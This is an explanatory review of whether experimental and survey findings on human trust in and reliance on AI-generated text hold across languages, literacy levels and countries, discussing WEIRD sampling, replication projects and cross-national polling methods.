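# Whether findings on trust in AI text transfer across languages and literacy levels

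## What is known about trust in AI text, and from whom

Large language models are AI systems that learn patterns from existing writing and produce text by predicting what comes next. Machine text is what these models produce, including text that a device reads aloud. People encounter it in chatbot answers, summaries above search results and voice assistants. A model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, so psychologists, economists and specialists in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have run many experiments on when people believe machine text and when they act on it. Most of these experiments recruited English speakers who read well and signed up online. Researchers mostly do not yet know whether the results hold for people who use other languages, who read little or not at all, or who trust their institutions more or less than those participants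 do.

### Trust, belief and reliance

The word "trust" covers several things that researchers measure in different ways. Stated trust is how much survey respondents say they trust AI. A credibility judgment is a person's estimate of how likely a particular message is to be true. Reliance is acting on an AI answer instead of checking or ignoring it.

A person's stated trust, credibility judgments and reliance can differ. Suppose a man tells a pollster that he does not trust AI at all (stated trust). Later that evening, in a town he does not know, he asks a chatbot when the last bus leaves. He thinks the odds that the answer is right are about even (credibility judgment), but he walks to the stop anyway (reliance) because the ticket office has closed and his phone is nearly dead. The pollster would count him as a sceptic, but someone who saw him act on the answer would think he trusted AI.

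Overreliance means relying on an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for cases where people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

Counting how often people follow an AI doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One reader accepts exactly the 80 correct answers. Another accepts 80 answers at random, which on average means accepting 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejecting 16 correct ones. Both relied on the system 80 times, and both might give it the same trust score in a survey. Telling them apart requires comparing reliance with correctness, answer by answer.

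Few studies make this comparison. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results, and only 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Seven of these studies found that interventions such as explanations of the AI's advice improved appropriate reliance, five found that they made it worse, and six found no clear effect. So there is no established way to improve appropriate reliance, even in the populations that researchers study most.

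### What the English-language experiments found

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues gave 606 English-speaking participants four short encyclopedia entries, two from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT. Participants rated both kinds as equally competent and trustworthy, but found ChatGPT's entries clearer and slightly more engaging. A page layout that imitated ChatGPT's screen made no difference. The researchers had checked the ChatGPT entries and found no major mistakes, so readers were right to trust them. The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

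*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on what raises or lowers belief in AI search answers. Li and Aral recruited 4,927 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The sample roughly matched the adult population in gender and ethnicity, but people aged 65 or over made up 9% of the sample, compared with 22% of American adults. Everyone read the same nine answers, which Li and Aral had collected from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results. The questions included whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines.

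Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 800. One group saw the answers as ordinary search results and was told that AI had not produced them. The other five were told that AI had produced them. One of these five saw only the plain text, and the other four each saw one addition: clickable references, coloured highlighting to show which statements were more or less certain, the share of other users who had found the information helpful, or a short explanation of how AI search works. After each answer, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral call the average of these ratings (with "biased" reversed) trust, but in the terms above it is a credibility judgment.

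Compared with the plain AI answer, references raised the rating by 0.091 points and highlighting lowered it by 0.157 points. The explanation had no detectable effect on average. Reports of other users' opinions also had no detectable effect when Li and Aral pooled good and bad reports, but answers with bad reports scored 0.213 points lower than answers with good ones. These effects are small, since 0.091 points is about 1.5% of the scale's range.

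The most worrying finding is that ratings did not detectably change when Li and Aral replaced one sound reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This held even for the first answer participants saw, on which they spent more time than on later ones. Since each altered answer had only one bad reference, the experiment does not show how readers would treat an entirely false list. It does suggest that references raise belief among American readers whether or not they support the text.

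Green highlighting marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or none. Answers with orange alone scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours. No group saw green alone, so the design does not support Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the orange-only answers account for the whole average drop (half of 0.338 is 0.169), and the two-colour display had almost no effect. The safer reading is that visible signs of doubt lower belief. Whether doubt or confidence expressed in the wording has the same effect across languages is a separate question.

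In the experiment's main comparison, which is also its weakest, participants rated the answers 0.043 points higher when they believed that AI had not produced them. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments, about 27% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least that large, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The corresponding gap in willingness to share an answer with a friend was 0.141 points, and reshuffling rarely produced one that large.

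Participants in the experiment also didn't have to act on an answer. Li and Aral recorded clicks and time on the page, and people who gave higher ratings clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on the page. The ratings explained only about 0.1% of the variation in each measure. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about credibility judgments but very little about reliance.

The broadest recent survey of reliance on AI is Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026), which reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, many of which paid participants according to their decisions. Participants had no general preference for or against algorithms. They ignored useful systems in some settings and followed poor ones in others. Explaining how a system works often failed to help, and sometimes reduced trust because the system's logic looked strange to people. Evidence of how well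 a system performs helped more. Irlenbusch cites Filiz and colleagues, who found that people avoided a forecasting algorithm less once they had experienced its results. Telling people that AI was involved put them off in some experiments and made no difference in others.

Many of the systems in these experiments screen job applicants or make forecasts rather than write text for a reader. In the review, Irlenbusch presents the results as evidence about the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it appears, not as averages that apply to everyone. This seems appropriately cautious given who took part.

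### Who took part

*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough count of participants by country. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and CHI is the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The paper covers the conference's proceedings from 2016 to 2020. Of the 2,768 papers that studied people, only 1,076 named the participants' country or allowed a reader to infer it. Those papers contained 1,507 separate samples, 73% of which came from Western countries, which hold less than 12% of the world's population. Samples from the United States appeared in 493 of the 1,076 papers. No samples came from 102 of the world's 195 countries.

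Participants' education levels were even more skewed. In the 667 papers that gave enough detail, about 70% of participants were university students or graduates, while 0.05% (roughly 75 of 149,068 people) had no formal schooling.

This count is old, and it covers all research on computer use, of which trust in AI is a small part. The Western share was also falling, from 84% of samples in 2016 to 70% in 2020. But counts closer to the subject also found Western majorities. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites an analysis of papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in which 84% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 focused on Western populations. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters, 2024) reviewed more than 200 experiments on how people respond to AI systems that explain their outputs. Most sampled only Western populations and drew conclusions about people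 in general. *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction* (Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) still described the field's main venues as predominantly Western in focus, though it relied on earlier counts.

Recruitment explains much of why little is known about how language skill affects trust in AI text. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an experiment on inappropriate reliance on AI assistants, recruited participants from Prolific who lived in Britain or the United States and described themselves as fluent in English. This is sensible for a single experiment because it keeps differences in language skill from muddying the result. But when most experiments make the same choice, they cannot show how those differences affect trust.

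None of these figures counts languages. Linxen and colleagues recorded where participants lived, their education and their income, so a sample from India might consist entirely of engineers reading English. Studies that look international can have the same gap. Li and Aral also measured how often Google returned AI answers in seven countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Brazil, but removed every query that was not in English.

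### The people the samples leave out

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training and testing AI, but it can still have many speakers. Hausa, for example, has tens of millions in West Africa and is usually considered low-resource. Models tend to make more mistakes in such languages, so readers may face a different risk when they believe an answer, even if they are just as willing to believe it as readers of other languages.

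An oral culture is a community in which people pass on and check knowledge mainly by speech. Living in one is different from being unable to read. Some members of an oral culture read well, and an adult who cannot read may live in a city where people handle important matters in writing.

Literacy has several meanings that are easily confused. Reading literacy is the ability to read and understand written text. Digital literacy is the ability to use devices and to find and judge information with them. AI literacy is knowing roughly what AI systems do, how they fail and how to check them. A person can have one kind without another. For example, a market trader who cannot read may send voice messages and compare prices by phone, and a professor who reads very well may think that a chatbot looks up each answer in a database.

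Years of schooling are a poor stand-in for any of these. Li and Aral found that references raised belief more among participants without a college degree than among those with one, but their data do not support the conclusion that references would have the largest effect on people who cannot read. Everyone in the "no degree" group could complete a written survey in English, and only 0.67% of the whole sample, about 33 people, had not finished high school. People who cannot read the references, or who hear the answer without them, differ from these participants in more than schooling.

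### Three senses of transfer

A finding transfers when it holds in a population other than the one researchers studied. "Holds" can mean that the effect points the same way (same direction), that it is equally large (same size), or that the baseline average is the same (same level). The invented numbers below are average credibility ratings, on a seven-point scale, for one AI answer with and without references.

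| Population | Without references | With references | Effect | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking sample | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 | (the original finding) |
| Population A | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 | direction and size |
| Population B | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 | direction and level |
| Population C | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 | level only |

The effect of references on belief replicates in Population A, but a researcher who reports only that would leave out that people there believe the answer far more to begin with. In Population B, the effect is a quarter of its original size, which a report that it "replicated" would not show. In Population C, people start with the same level of belief as the English-speaking sample, but references lower it, so a survey that measured only the starting level would miss the difference.

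Which sense matters depends on the decision. A designer choosing whether to display references needs to know the direction of the effect and perhaps its size. Someone estimating how many people will act on a wrong medical answer needs to know the level of reliance, because one cannot tell from a credibility rating of 5.0 how many of those people would take the medicine.

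## Three answers to whether the findings transfer

Psychologists have long argued about whether findings from one population hold in others. Their arguments lead to three positions on trust in AI text. On the universal view, English-language findings hold nearly everywhere because they rest on habits of mind that all people share. On the recalibration view, an effect has the same direction everywhere, but researchers must measure its size again for each language and population. On the local view, trust itself is a different thing where language, schooling or institutions differ, so researchers must first find out what it consists of in each place.

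### The universal view

People tend to believe fluent text because it is easy to take in. A confident tone suggests knowledge, and few people have time to check most of what they read. None of this seems to depend on language or education. One plausible reading of Li and Aral's results is that Americans overlook bad references because checking is tedious. If so, people in Jakarta probably find checking tedious too.

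The best evidence for this view comes from two large projects that ran the same experiments in many countries, though neither tested machine text. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published psychology experiments, each in about half of 125 samples. The samples totaled 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 experiments produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15 in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

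The effects varied little between samples, which is the important result for transfer. In 17 of the 28 experiments, a standard test detected no variation beyond chance, and in the other 11 the variation was mostly slight. Klein and colleagues estimated tau, the standard deviation of an effect's true size across samples. Tau exceeded 0.20 for one effect and was around 0.10 for eight more. Results differed little between samples from more and less WEIRD countries. Klein and colleagues concluded that the results depended more on which effect they studied than on where they studied it.

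The failed replications also affect whether findings transfer, because a finding that is false among English speakers can't be extended to other groups. Many findings about trust in AI text rest on a single experiment, so some may fail to replicate among English speakers before anyone tests them elsewhere.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, object that the samples were too alike to reveal cultural differences. Americans made up 39% of the participants, and all the samples came from universities or from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The split between more and less WEIRD countries was also crude, since it grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but put Uruguay in the other group. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a measure of cultural distance from the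 United States based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On this measure, 91% of the samples scored below 0.15, while the most distant countries score about 0.3.

Their simulations show why this matters. They assumed that an effect shrinks in proportion to a country's cultural distance from the United States:

effect in a country = US effect × (1 − k × distance ÷ greatest distance)

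When k is 0, culture makes no difference, and when k is 1, the effect is zero in the most distant country. Suppose k is 1, the greatest distance is 0.3 and the US effect is 0.5. The effect would be zero in the most distant country but above 0.25 in 91% of the samples. Someone who saw only those samples could easily conclude that the effect was universal.

Still, when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the original data with their finer measure, the conclusions barely changed. The project is good evidence that effects transfer among students and online workers in countries culturally close to the United States, but very weak evidence about anyone else.

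Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, came closer to this report's subject because they measured credibility judgments. In early 2021 they showed each of 34,286 social media users 20 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. The experiment ran in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Tagalog. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group rated how accurate each headline was, and the other three rated how likely they would be to share it. Of these three, one received no preparation, one first judged the accuracy of an unrelated headline (an "accuracy prompt"), and one first read four tips on spotting false news.

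In all 16 countries, participants on average rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and people who scored higher on a short test of analytic thinking were slightly better at telling the two apart. A test score one standard deviation higher went with a gap between ratings of true and false headlines that was about 3.4 percentage points wider. Countries differed much more in belief in false headlines. Participants in India believed them more than twice as much as participants in Britain did, while belief in true headlines varied little between countries.

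Arechar and colleagues conclude that remedies developed with WEIRD participants may work across cultures if they are "rooted in basic psychological mechanisms". Andrew Guess, a political scientist who had earlier tested tips of this kind in the United States and India, told the journalist Chana Schoenberger that the mechanisms are "similar around the world". Arechar and colleagues' numbers seem sound. Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the main analyses in *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"* and got closely matching results, though inconsistencies between the research plan and the published article made it hard to judge how closely the team had followed the plan.

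The sample is a bigger limitation. All participants could read a survey and had a social media account, and in some countries they were much better educated than the general population. Nigerians and South Africans answered in English. The researchers also excluded people who failed simple attention checks, which weakens the experiment as a test of a theory about limited attention. The experiment therefore supports the universal view for people who read widely spoken languages online, but does not test it for people who cannot read.

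### The recalibration view

The same experiment fits the recalibration view at least as well. The accuracy prompt made people more selective about what they would share, and on average it worked about twice as well as the tips. But its effect varied by country. Arechar and colleagues estimated that about 74% of this variation reflected real differences and the rest sampling error. They detected no real variation in the effect of the tips.

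The researchers' explanation is that a prompt reminds people to use judgment they already have, so it can help only where people share headlines they would recognise as false if asked. The prompt worked better in countries where people judged accuracy well but shared carelessly, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 16 countries. But part of that correlation is an artefact. The researchers calculated both carelessness and the prompt's effect by subtracting the results of the same unprompted group, so chance errors in that group push both numbers in the same direction. The explanation is still plausible, and it shows how one mechanism can produce a large effect in one country and almost none in another.

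Few people have explicitly argued for this position about AI. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) probably come closest in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, which calls for safety evaluations that take account of language and culture. Braver and Braver (2022), writing about psychology in general, argue that researchers can extend their claims step by step with tools such as meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of separate studies).

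Here is how pooling would work with invented numbers. Suppose references raise belief by 0.40 points in English-language experiments, and a small pilot study in Swahili finds an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.20. The pilot might have found a real difference or just been unlucky. If 0.40 is also the average across all populations, the best estimate for Swahili readers is a weighted average of the two results, in which the pilot gets this weight:

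weight on the pilot = tau² ÷ (tau² + standard error²)

If tau is 0.10, the pilot gets a weight of 0.2 and the estimate is 0.34. If tau is 0.40, the pilot gets a weight of 0.8 and the estimate falls to 0.16. The result therefore depends heavily on tau, which researchers can estimate only from populations already studied. A value from social media users in 16 countries might suit Swahili speakers who read the news on their phones, but it might be far too low for farmers who have never been to school.

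The direction of an effect may also fail to transfer. Suppose an effect's true size follows a bell curve across populations, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation (tau) of 0.10. The effect would be reversed in about 7% of populations, or about 31% if the average were 0.05. Many effects on trust in machine text are small, so even slight variation could reverse some of them. However, effects close to zero seldom varied detectably in Many Labs 2, which suggests that small effects may also have a small tau.

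### The local view

On the local view, a rating scale can fail to measure how people decide what to believe, and correcting the scores for culture would not help. For example, in a village where people check a claim by asking who made it and whether that person has been right before, a researcher might play a woman a chatbot's spoken answer and ask her to rate its accuracy from one to seven. She may give a number out of politeness, but she would normally ask who says so, and that question has no clear answer for a chatbot.

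*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), the review that introduced the term WEIRD, is the most influential support for this position. It compared results across the behavioural sciences and found substantial differences between populations. Its more controversial claim, which Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) summarises, is that WEIRD participants tend to be outliers on traits that vary, including visual perception, fairness and cooperation. If that also holds for trust, English-speaking samples are a poor baseline even for recalibration.

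Recruiting more varied participants would solve only part of the problem. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* locates the bias in the field's theories, methods and institutions as well as its samples. If that is right, translating an American trust questionnaire into Hausa would carry American assumptions about trust into the new study.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the samples are too narrow but doubt that the differences always run deep. They suggest that in economic games, where participants divide or exchange money, people from different societies may simply understand the situation differently. Similarly, a participant in an AI study who suspects that the researcher works for the chatbot's maker might rate its answers generously but ignore them at home. This is a good reason to distrust ratings from a single experiment. The objection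 is weaker if people also misunderstand the chatbot in daily life, because the misunderstanding would then affect how much they rely on it.

Another weakness of "WEIRD" is that it does not explain which findings should vary, or why. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan accept this. With Schimmelpfennig and other colleagues, they also describe the word as a rhetorical device for raising awareness and want researchers to predict where an effect will differ.

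Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, raises a similar worry on statistical grounds. Psychologists normally treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, and their margins of error allow for the chance that other people would have responded differently. They rarely do the same for the texts, tasks or research sites, even when they draw conclusions about texts or tasks in general. As a result, their margins of error are too small for the claims they make.

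Li and Aral's experiment, with thousands of participants but only nine AI answers, illustrates the problem. Suppose the effect of references varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Using only nine answers to draw a conclusion about AI answers in general then creates a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √9, or 0.1 points. That is larger than the effect they measured (0.091 points), and adding participants would not reduce it. The problem is worse for languages, because an experiment in one language gives no information about how much the effect varies between languages. Arechar and colleagues partly addressed these problems by using 45 headlines and allowing for variation between headlines and between countries, but all the headlines were about COVID-19.

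Lakens and colleagues dispute Yarkoni's diagnosis in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argue that his proposal cannot work because nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept. For example, researchers have no complete list of possible measures of trust from which to draw a sample. Lakens and colleagues add that psychology already has established ways to evaluate whether a finding generalises, either by trying to refute a theory or by gathering support for it.

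Donkin, Szollosi and Bramley give what seems the more useful answer in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021). They argue that repeating an experiment in many places does not show what will happen in the next one, especially since people behave differently once they know more. Generalising requires a theory of why the effect occurs. For instance, references might raise belief because readers learned at school that serious writing cites its sources, or because any extra detail makes an answer look thorough. If the first explanation is right, references should do little for people who never learned the convention, but if the second is right, they should work for nearly everyone who can see them. One well-chosen comparison could separate these explanations better than repeating the experiment with graduates in ten more countries.

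This reply gives little support for applying English-language results elsewhere, because Li and Aral showed that references raise ratings but did not establish why. It also raises the problem that findings may not hold over time. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen argued decades ago that psychology is a kind of history because its findings do not stay stable. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* recounts this argument along with a reply by Schlenker, who accused Gergen of "undue pessimism". Schlenker may well be right about perception or memory, but beliefs about chatbots can change within a year or two, so even a finding from the same country may go out of date.

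### What each view predicts

The three views predict different answers to six questions that researchers have begun to test. Some of these questions use terms that need defining. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, the press and science. A hedge is wording that expresses doubt, such as "I think", and an AI label is a notice telling readers that AI wrote or helped write a text. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the same score means the same thing in every group.

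None of the authors above made predictions on all six questions, so the entries below are inferences from their positions. The local view is the hardest to test, because "things will differ" fits almost any result. Its predictions in the table are therefore differences in kind, such as an effect that reverses or a scale that measures something else. A difference in initial trust would not by itself refute the universal view, since the same mechanism can work from different starting levels.

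| Question | Universal view | Recalibration view | Local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey gaps between countries | Gaps mostly reflect answering habits and experience with AI; the same things raise and lower trust everywhere. | Gaps are partly real, and the same things affect trust by different amounts. | Questionnaires lack measurement invariance, so comparing countries' scores is meaningless. |
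| Institutional trust | It has the same relationship with trust in AI everywhere, of similar strength. | The relationship has the same direction everywhere, but its strength varies. | The direction varies: AI seems an extension of institutions in some places and an escape from them in others. |
| Hedges | A hedge lowers reliance by about the same amount in every language. | A hedge lowers reliance everywhere, but by less where speakers hedge routinely. | A translated hedge can express something else, such as politeness, and leave reliance unchanged or raise it. |
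| AI labels | Labels have a similar effect everywhere, probably a small one. | Labels shift belief in the same direction everywhere, by an amount that depends on people's experience with AI. | Labels lower belief in some places and raise it in others, depending on what "AI" means to people. |
| Low-resource languages | Readers miss fluent errors about as often as English readers do. | Readers miss errors in every language, but how often depends on how natural the text sounds and what they can check. | Readers use different signs of error, so detection rates in English are no guide. |
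| Listening | Fluent, confident speech raises belief about as much as fluent, confident text. | Speech has the same kind of effect, but its size differs because listeners cannot easily reread or see references. | In oral cultures, belief depends on who is speaking and who vouches for them, so fluency matters little. |

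## Do survey gaps between countries show real differences in trust?

Pollsters have repeatedly found that people in poorer countries say they trust AI more than people in richer ones do. If the gap is real, the level of trust found among English-speaking participants does not transfer to other countries, even if references and other features of a text affect trust the same way everywhere. But countries' scores can also differ because of who took the survey, how respondents use rating scales, or what they thought the question meant.

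### The pattern

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it with some funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They used the International Monetary Fund's division of countries into advanced and emerging economies. In emerging economies, which include Nigeria, India, Poland and Chile, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The share was highest in Nigeria, at 79%, and lowest in Finland, at 25%, just below Japan, at 28%.

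The charts give the question as "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by a particular use. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and the researchers counted the top three answers as trust. They randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI (which includes chatbots), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The trust score combines willingness to rely on an AI's output with willingness to share information with it, so someone who believes what a chatbot tells her but would never share her medical history with it might score as ambivalent.

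Polls from 2026 show the same pattern. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a 32-country survey published in June, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous. In September, Ipsos (2026) added AI chatbots to its yearly index of how trustworthy people find doctors, politicians and other professions. On average across 31 countries, 23% found chatbots trustworthy and 40% untrustworthy. Majorities in nine countries, all English-speaking or European, called them untrustworthy.

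Two other polling organisations published 37-country surveys within a week of each other that September. Pew Research Center reported pessimism about jobs and inequality, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup reported that optimism outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two headline findings can both be true, because someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to cause job losses. The surveys also agree that worry is concentrated in richer countries. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy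 countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

Two surveys from 2025 help test whether the gap is real. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* used in-person interviews in poorer countries. In *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked respondents about AI answers they had seen.

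| Survey | Date | Countries | What people answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 | Willingness to trust AI | 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |
| Pew Research Center | January to June 2025 | 25 | Whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | Median of 34% more concerned, 42% equally both, 16% more excited |
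| Reuters Institute | June to July 2025 | 6 | Trust in AI search answers, among those who had seen any | 50% trust them |
| Ipsos | Published June 2026 | 32 | Excitement and nervousness about products and services that use AI | Nearly equal overall |
| Lippert | Published September 2026 | 37 | AI's effects on jobs, among other things | More expect job losses than job growth |
| Diego-Rosell | Published September 2026 | 37 | Feelings about AI | Optimism outweighs concern |
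| Ipsos | Published September 2026 | 31 | Whether AI chatbots are trustworthy | 23% trustworthy, 40% untrustworthy |

### Who took the surveys

Gillespie and colleagues recruited from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. The samples matched each country's population fairly well on age, gender and region, with some exceptions. But the researchers acknowledge that university graduates were overrepresented in the samples from emerging economies. Graduates made up 87% of the Indian sample, 82% of the Egyptian and 78% of the Nigerian, compared with 56% of the American. The researchers add that online respondents in emerging economies also tend to be younger, richer and more urban than the population as a whole.

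Graduates in the study trusted AI more than other people did, so a sample with too many graduates would overstate national trust. Suppose that in some country 80% of graduates and 60% of everyone else trust AI, and one adult in ten has a degree. The true national figure would be 62%, but a sample in which 87% have degrees would give 77%. That 15-point difference could account for much of an 18-point gap between countries.

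The researchers checked for this by comparing countries while holding age and education constant, and the gap remained. This suggests that trust does differ between graduates in different countries, but it is much weaker evidence about people with little schooling, because only 1% of the Indian sample, or about ten people, had gone no further than lower secondary school. Statistical adjustment can't recover the views of hundreds of millions of people from ten members of an online panel, who may be unusual in other ways too.

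The figures on AI use show how unusual these samples were. In the panel, 92% of Indians said they used AI at least every few months. In Pew Research Center's face-to-face interviews at about the same time, only 14% of Indians said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya and about half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. The 92% and 14% figures are unlikely to describe the same population, although people can use a tool they have heard little about.

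Pew Research Center also used face-to-face interviews in Nigeria, Indonesia, Brazil and several other countries, which can include people who are offline or cannot read. Concern did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Brazil was among the most concerned, along with the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. South Korea, an advanced economy, was the least concerned, at 16%. No more than three in ten adults were mainly excited in any country, and within countries people with less education generally leaned further towards concern. The enthusiasm in online samples from poorer countries is therefore probably due in large part to who is online. But sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Lippert still reports more widespread concern in high-income countries.

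Gallup's 2026 questionnaire raises a different sampling problem. It first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the attitude questions for those who have not. This avoids collecting opinions that people don't have. But where few people have heard of AI, the results describe a small and probably better-educated part of the population, so it is risky to compare them with results from a country where nearly everyone has heard of it.

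### How people use rating scales

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says, perhaps to be polite. Others prefer the ends of a scale, or the middle. If these habits are more common in some countries, they can create gaps in stated trust between countries even when people feel the same.

Which answering habits affect the results depends on how researchers summarise the answers. Gillespie and colleagues counted both "somewhat willing" and "completely willing" as trust, so a tendency to choose extreme answers hardly affects their percentages. A tendency to choose the middle option lowers them, because "neither willing nor unwilling" counts as not trusting. In their questions about emotions, however, the middle option was "moderately", and they counted moderately worried people as worried. A habit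 of choosing the middle option would therefore make a country look both less trusting and more worried.

Questions that pull in opposite directions offer a rough test for a habit of agreeing. In the same study, 82% of people in emerging economies were optimistic about AI and 56% were worried. In advanced economies, 61% were optimistic and 64% worried. A habit of agreeing should raise both figures, whereas a more favourable attitude should raise optimism and reduce worry. If a more favourable attitude moves optimism and worry by equal amounts, the differences between the two groups of countries split as follows:

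habit + attitude = 82 − 61 = 21 points

habit − attitude = 56 − 64 = −8 points

The habit then accounts for 6.5 points and the attitude for 14.5. This estimate is rough, since people in emerging economies may really feel more of both emotions, and it concerns optimism rather than trust. Still, it suggests that politeness alone cannot explain the gap among people who join online panels.

The Ipsos index provides another check because it measures how readily people in each country call anyone trustworthy. For each country, the pollsters subtracted the percentage of "untrustworthy" ratings from the percentage of "trustworthy" ones across all the professions. India had the highest balance of the 31 countries, so Indians' high trust in AI may partly reflect a general readiness to give favourable ratings. But every Latin American country surveyed had a negative balance, even though Latin Americans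 tend to be positive about AI. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the more trusting countries in the index, yet all three were near the bottom when Gillespie and colleagues asked whether AI systems are trustworthy. A general habit of giving high or low ratings can't produce this pattern. Confidence in particular institutions might, but that would need separate evidence.

### Whether a score means the same thing everywhere

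Even with perfect samples and no response styles, a questionnaire might lack measurement invariance, so that a trust score means one thing in Hindi and another in English. To test for invariance, researchers treat each answer to a survey question as a product of trust, which nobody can observe directly:

answer = starting point + slope × trust + chance

The slope is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. The starting point is the answer that a person with no trust at all would give. Researchers fit this model to several questions about trust in all countries at once, then make it stricter in steps:

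- For configural invariance, the same questions must go together in every country.
- For metric invariance, each question must also have the same slope everywhere.
- For scalar invariance, each question must have the same starting point as well.

If the model fits the data much worse after a step, that kind of invariance does not hold. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index, which measures fit from 0 to 1, should fall by no more than 0.01.

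Equal slopes are enough to compare relationships, such as whether younger people trust AI more in both India and Germany. Comparing averages also requires equal starting points. Suppose Brazilians and Americans trust AI equally, but the Portuguese wording sounds like a smaller commitment, so Brazilians answer 0.6 points higher at every level of trust. The wording alone would then produce a gap as large as the one Gillespie and colleagues found, with averages of 4.4 in Brazil and 3.8 in the United States.

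To make the questions equivalent, the researchers had one translator put them into each language and another translate them back into English. They also report high reliability, meaning that people who scored high on one question in a set tended to score high on the others. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot establish equal starting points. A translated question can match the original when put back into English and still sound more or less demanding to the people who read it, and answers can be consistent even if a country's scores all run half a point too high. The other polls mostly report answers to one question at a time, and nobody can test invariance with a single question.

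The test also cannot distinguish a habit of agreeing from greater trust if the habit raises the answers to every trust question in proportion to that question's slope. Questions worded in opposite directions help, because a person who agrees both that AI is reliable and that nobody should rely on it is probably agreeing out of habit.

Statistics also cannot show what people had in mind when they answered. To find out, researchers use cognitive interviews, in which they ask people how they understood a question and chose their answer. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 such interviews that Gallup conducted in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025, while preparing the AI questions for its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries.

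The interviewers tested a definition of AI as what lets machines do tasks that normally take human thought, but it confused people more than it helped them. When asked what AI meant without being given a definition, people generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Gallup's final version lists common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and names AI tools chosen for each country. This is probably the better choice, but it means that people in different countries now read slightly different questions. Lau and Nugroho say that Gallup will monitor whether the definition produces comparable answers.

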